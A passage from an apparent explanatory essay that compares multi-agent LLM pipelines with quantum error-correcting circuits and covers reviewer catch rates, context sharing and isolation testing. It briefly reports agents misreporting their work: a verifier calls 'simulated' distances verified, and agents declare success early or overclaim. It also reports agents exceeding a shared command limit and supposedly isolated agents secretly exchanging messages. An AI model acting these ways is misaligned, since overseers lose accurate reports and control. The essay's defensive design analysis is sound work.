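| The orchestrator miscopies a figure into the report | 2 | 2 | The reviewer, as before |
| The reviewer objects to a correct figure | 2 | 2 | The orchestrator opens the source |
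| The agents' model has learned something false about pumps | 7 | 7 | The reviewer, if its model has not learned the same thing |

A fault can do harm even if it reaches few contexts. In the original design, a mistaken objection reached only two, but it would have led the orchestrator to replace a correct figure with a wrong one, and no later step would have caught the error.

A fault in the search tool could still affect six components: the five subagents and the reviewer. The harness could run a few searches with known answers before the subagents start, which would catch an outdated index but not an isolated wrong price. Moving two of the subagents to a search service with a separate index would reduce the number of affected components to four.

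The changes also add work for the reviewer, which used to make one check and now makes at least seven, on the briefs, each subagent's findings and the report. Everything passes through the reviewer, just as a single ancilla touches all the qubits of a check. Starting each check with an empty context serves the same purpose as using a fresh ancilla, because a wrong idea from one check cannot carry over into the next.

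### What a reviewer is worth

The gain from a reviewer depends on the share of mistakes it catches. Suppose each of the five subagents makes a mistake 5 per cent of the time, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 22.6 per cent. If the reviewer catches 80 per cent of mistakes, each subagent has a 1 per cent chance of making one that goes uncaught, and the chance of at least one uncaught mistake is 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9 per cent. If the reviewer catches only 40 per cent because it is prone to the same mistakes as the subagents, that chance is 14.1 per cent.

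The orchestrator also makes mistakes 5 per cent of the time, and the original design has no protection against a wrong brief. The table shows the chance that the final report contains at least one error.

| Errors included | Reviewer catches 80% | Reviewer catches 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Subagents only | 4.9% | 14.1% |
| Subagents, and an orchestrator that nobody checks | 9.7% | 18.4% |
| Subagents and orchestrator, both checked by the reviewer | 5.9% | 16.7% |

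Even if review caught every subagent error, the failure rate could not fall below the orchestrator's 5 per cent. With the better reviewer, also checking the orchestrator removes nearly as many failures as perfecting the review of the subagents would.

Sharing the notes doesn't change the 22.6 per cent chance that a report has at least one wrong section before review, but it can increase the number of wrong sections. With separate notes, the average report has 0.25 wrong sections. If one subagent's mistake always spreads to the other four, the average is 1.13, about four and a half times as many.

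These figures are illustrative, so a designer has to measure the real catch rate. One way is to plant errors at each place on the fault list, one per run, and compare the results with runs that have no planted error. A precise estimate takes more runs than people tend to expect. If a reviewer catches 40 of 50 planted errors, its true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 67 to 89 per cent.

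Wang and colleagues' study of failed runs supports giving the reviewer its own access to evidence. In 72 per cent of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88 per cent of those cases no agent acted on it. They judged that an independent reviewer reading this neglected evidence could have caught the error in 74 per cent of the runs, and that a fixed task statement agreed at the start could have in 67 per cent. Nobody reran the agents with these checks in place, so these last two figures are upper estimates.

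The pipeline also needs a way to correct the errors it catches. A problem was noticed in 31 per cent of the runs, but no response fully removed the error. Typically the orchestrator made a new plan based on the same false assumption. For each check, the audit should therefore record who corrects the brief, note or plan that contains the error.

The reviewer in the example needs the customer's original request because extra review cannot make up for a missing fact. In *Global Coherence*, Heng (2026) gave a model 40 tasks whose answers depended on one event in a history of changes. The model solved all 40 when it could see the event. With the event hidden, it solved between 12 and 17, and guessing would give about 13. Longer reasoning, majority votes and added reviewer roles did not help significantly, but adding one sentence that stated the event brought the score back to 40.

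### Separate or shared contexts

The redesigned pipeline stops a subagent's mistake from reaching the other subagents, but it also stops them from noticing that their findings contradict each other. The main design choice is how much context agents should share, and in June 2025 two companies published opposite advice on this a day apart.

*Don't Build Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2025) argues that agents should share their full working records, not just messages, and that the safest default is a single agent that does everything in sequence. Yan works at Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. In his example, an orchestrator splits the job of copying the mobile game Flappy Bird between two subagents. One builds a background that looks like a different game, the other builds a bird that doesn't match it, and a third agent has to combine the two. Sending both subagents the original request does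 not solve this, because each makes many small choices that the other cannot see.

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes the opposite design. A lead agent sends out several subagents, each with its own context, to search in parallel and return condensed findings. The system outperformed a single agent by 90.2 per cent on Anthropic's internal research test. It also used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and Anthropic attributed most of the benefit to the extra tokens. The company advised against the design for tasks where all agents need the same context, and said that most coding work has few parts that can be done in parallel. The two companies therefore disagreed less than they seemed to, since Anthropic was mainly describing agents that read and the other company agents that write.

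Both have since moved towards a middle position. Yan's rule in *Multi-Agents* (2026) is that several agents may contribute ideas but only one should make changes. Cognition's reviewer agent starts without knowing how the code was written, and finds an average of two bugs in each set of changes that Devin submits, about 58 per cent of them severe. Yan attributes this to the reviewer's short context and its need to work out the code's purpose for itself. He expects little trouble from running both agents on the same model, because he assumes it is well trained. The correlated errors measured in the previous section give reason to doubt this, and the number of bugs found doesn't show how many both agents missed.

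Anthropic's later guide, *Building multi-agent systems*, recommends starting with one agent, because groups of agents typically use three to ten times as many tokens for the same task. It advises dividing work by the information it needs instead of by the type of work, so the agent that writes a feature should also write its tests, but it recommends a separate agent for verification. The main danger is that the verification agent declares success after one or two tests pass, so its instructions should require it to run the full set.

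Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* also keeps shared state as one of its five designs, for agents that build on each other's findings. In November 2026, Anthropic described a team of 1,000 agents that used a shared database to reproduce a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. A program can check every step of a formal proof, so a wrong entry in that database is much easier to catch than a wrong price in a notes file.

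### Why separate readers miss contradictions

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency*, measured how separate contexts affect the handling of contradictions. They took 11 tasks in which an agent reviews a company's documents and reports warning signs, and created 73 conflicts by changing a number in some documents but not in others. Three models worked with similar budgets under three policies: a single agent did everything, the lead agent could delegate if it chose, or the lead had to divide the documents among workers and could not read them itself. The table gives the percentage of conflicts that got through each stage.

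| Policy | Agents read both numbers | Both numbers reached the lead | Report flagged the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 50.2 | 50.2 | 16.2 |
| Optional delegation | 62.8 | 54.8 | 24.2 |
| Required delegation | 68.7 | 24.4 | 13.2 |

Requiring delegation produced the most evidence but the fewest flagged conflicts. Most of the loss occurred when workers reported to the lead. A worker that sees only one of two conflicting numbers has no reason to think it important and may leave it out of its summary. Similarly, a check on only one of two qubits cannot show whether they agree.

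The results also depended on whether the same worker read both conflicting numbers. When one worker read both, required delegation flagged 34.2 per cent of the conflicts, compared with 22.5 per cent for a single agent on the same cases. When different workers read them, required delegation flagged 10.0 per cent, compared with 18.9 per cent for the single agent. Even when both numbers reached the lead, required delegation flagged only 17.1 per cent of the conflicts if separate workers had reported them, compared with 72.2 per cent if one worker had reported both. The 17.1 per cent figure is based on only about 35 cases.

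Optional delegation did best with all three models, but this doesn't by itself show that a mixed design is better. The two GPT models delegated in fewer than half of their runs, and their workers reported both numbers for only one conflict in 146, so their lead agents found nearly everything themselves. The required-delegation setup also forced the lead to delegate, divided the documents and kept the lead away from them, so Zhang and colleagues cannot say how much each change contributed.

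Delegation works better for finding problems that do not require such comparisons. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), requiring agents to use subagents raised the share of files they read from 86.9 to 97.3 per cent and the share of planted defects they reported from 49.9 to 69.6 per cent. A plausible explanation is that an agent can recognize a defect by reading one file, but has to compare two passages to find a contradiction.

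### One agent with the same budget

Extra tokens can also make a group of agents look better than it is. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave a single agent and five kinds of team the same number of thinking tokens, the tokens a model spends on reasoning before it answers. They tested four models from three families on questions that required combining several facts. Except at the smallest budget, where the models hardly reasoned at all, the single agent was the best or statistically tied with the best. At 500 tokens, for example, it averaged 39.0 per cent correct, compared with 38.0 per cent for agents that debated and 37.6 per cent for a chain of agents.

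They explain this with the data processing inequality, a theorem from information theory. Let C be everything a single agent can read, and let M be the messages that a team of agents writes from C. M contains at most as much information about the right answer as C does, so an agent answering from M can do no better than one that makes perfect use of C.

Real models do not make perfect use of a long context, so a team of agents can outperform a single one. The Decoder's *Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute* reports that structured teams beat the single agent when the researchers had heavily corrupted the input text. The theorem also leaves out errors that the agents themselves create. A single agent rereads its early mistakes at every later step and has no separate context from which to check them. The experiments covered questions answered in text, without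 tools, so they provide little evidence about agents that change files or place orders.

### What to share and what to keep apart

These results suggest that all agents should receive the customer's request and any decision that binds more than one of them. Provisional conclusions are better kept in separate contexts until a reviewer has checked them. One agent should write the final result, with access to the original documents.

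For the pump comparison, the designer also has to restore the cross-checks that were lost when the work was split into separate contexts. Each subagent could fill in a fixed table with the supplier, item, unit, date and source of every figure, whether or not the figure seems important. An ordinary program could then look for rows that disagree, and giving two subagents some of the same documents would provide more rows to compare. Zhang and colleagues suggest structured reports and overlapping access to sources, but did not test structured reports.

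Comparing the agents' work in pairs may not catch every error. Heng describes three agents that record a length in metres, millimetres and inches. If one of them divides by 25 instead of 25.4, a length of one metre becomes 40 inches, and converting that back gives 1.016 metres. Each conversion looks plausible alone, and the mistake appears only when someone converts the length through all three units and back to metres. In 40 tasks that required merging several sets of terms, agents with separate views left hidden conflicts in nine. Checks on pairs found none of these conflicts. A check on the whole network removed them in all nine tasks, but somewhat reduced the quality of the repairs.

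A limit shared by a group of agents needs a single component to enforce it. Heng describes a team of three agents that shared a limit of 20 command runs. The team exceeded the limit in all five trials, although each agent had good reasons for its own commands. When the agents could see the running total, they still exceeded the limit in four trials. When the harness kept the count and refused the 21st command, no trial exceeded the limit.

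All of this assumes that separate contexts really are separate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that agents in one evaluation that were supposed to be isolated had been exchanging messages, so designers should test isolation. A simple test is to put a different random string in each agent's context and search all the other contexts, files and tool logs for it. Even if no string turns up elsewhere, information could still leak through channels that the agents didn't use during the test.

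### Where the comparison with circuits breaks down

Counting contexts works for agents because it does not depend on the content of the error. For any wrong claim, the auditor can find out who reads it and what evidence could contradict it. A circuit designer can also prove that a correction will remove any single error, but three differences prevent such a proof for agents.

Ordinary language has no agreed code for detecting errors. Flipping one bit of a Hamming codeword produces an invalid string, but "the pump handles 80 degrees" and "the pump handles 60 degrees" are both valid sentences, and the text alone doesn't show which is wrong. Without a defined distance between valid messages, nobody can state how many mistakes a group of agents can correct. Some kinds of work do have partial codes. An invoice must add up, a program must pass its tests, and a formal proof must satisfy a proof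 checker. Where possible, putting results into such a form lets an ordinary program check them for some errors.

Agents' mistakes also depend on one another, and a reviewer can miss an error even when it is working normally. A fault-tolerant circuit fails only when two faults occur, so its failure rate scales with the square of the fault rate, and halving the fault rate cuts failures to a quarter. With a reviewer that misses 20 per cent of errors, a single mistake can cause a failure. If the agents' error rate is p, the failure rate is then 0.2p, and halving p only halves the failures.

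Adding reviewers does not reduce errors as rapidly as repeated encoding either. A reviewer that catches 80 per cent of errors reduces an error rate of 5 per cent to 1 per cent. A second reviewer that caught 80 per cent of the rest would reduce it to 0.2 per cent. But the remaining errors are the ones the first reviewer missed, and a similar reviewer may miss many of them too. If it catches only 25 per cent of them, the rate falls to 0.75 per cent.

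Finally, a worker's confident explanation can persuade a reviewing agent to accept bad work, whereas an ancilla gives a wrong result only because of a fault. In one run that Wang and colleagues examined, a verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. Repeating the check helps less than it does in a circuit, because the same model reading the same text is likely to make the same mistake again. It is safer to show the reviewer the result and the sources without the worker's reasoning, and to have ordinary code or a person decide whether the pipeline may do anything it cannot undo.

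The measurements also go out of date. A circuit's list of faults stays valid as long as the hardware behaves the same way. When a developer replaces the model behind a group of agents, the number of contexts an error can reach stays the same, but every measured error rate and catch rate may change, so the designer has to plant the errors again to remeasure them.
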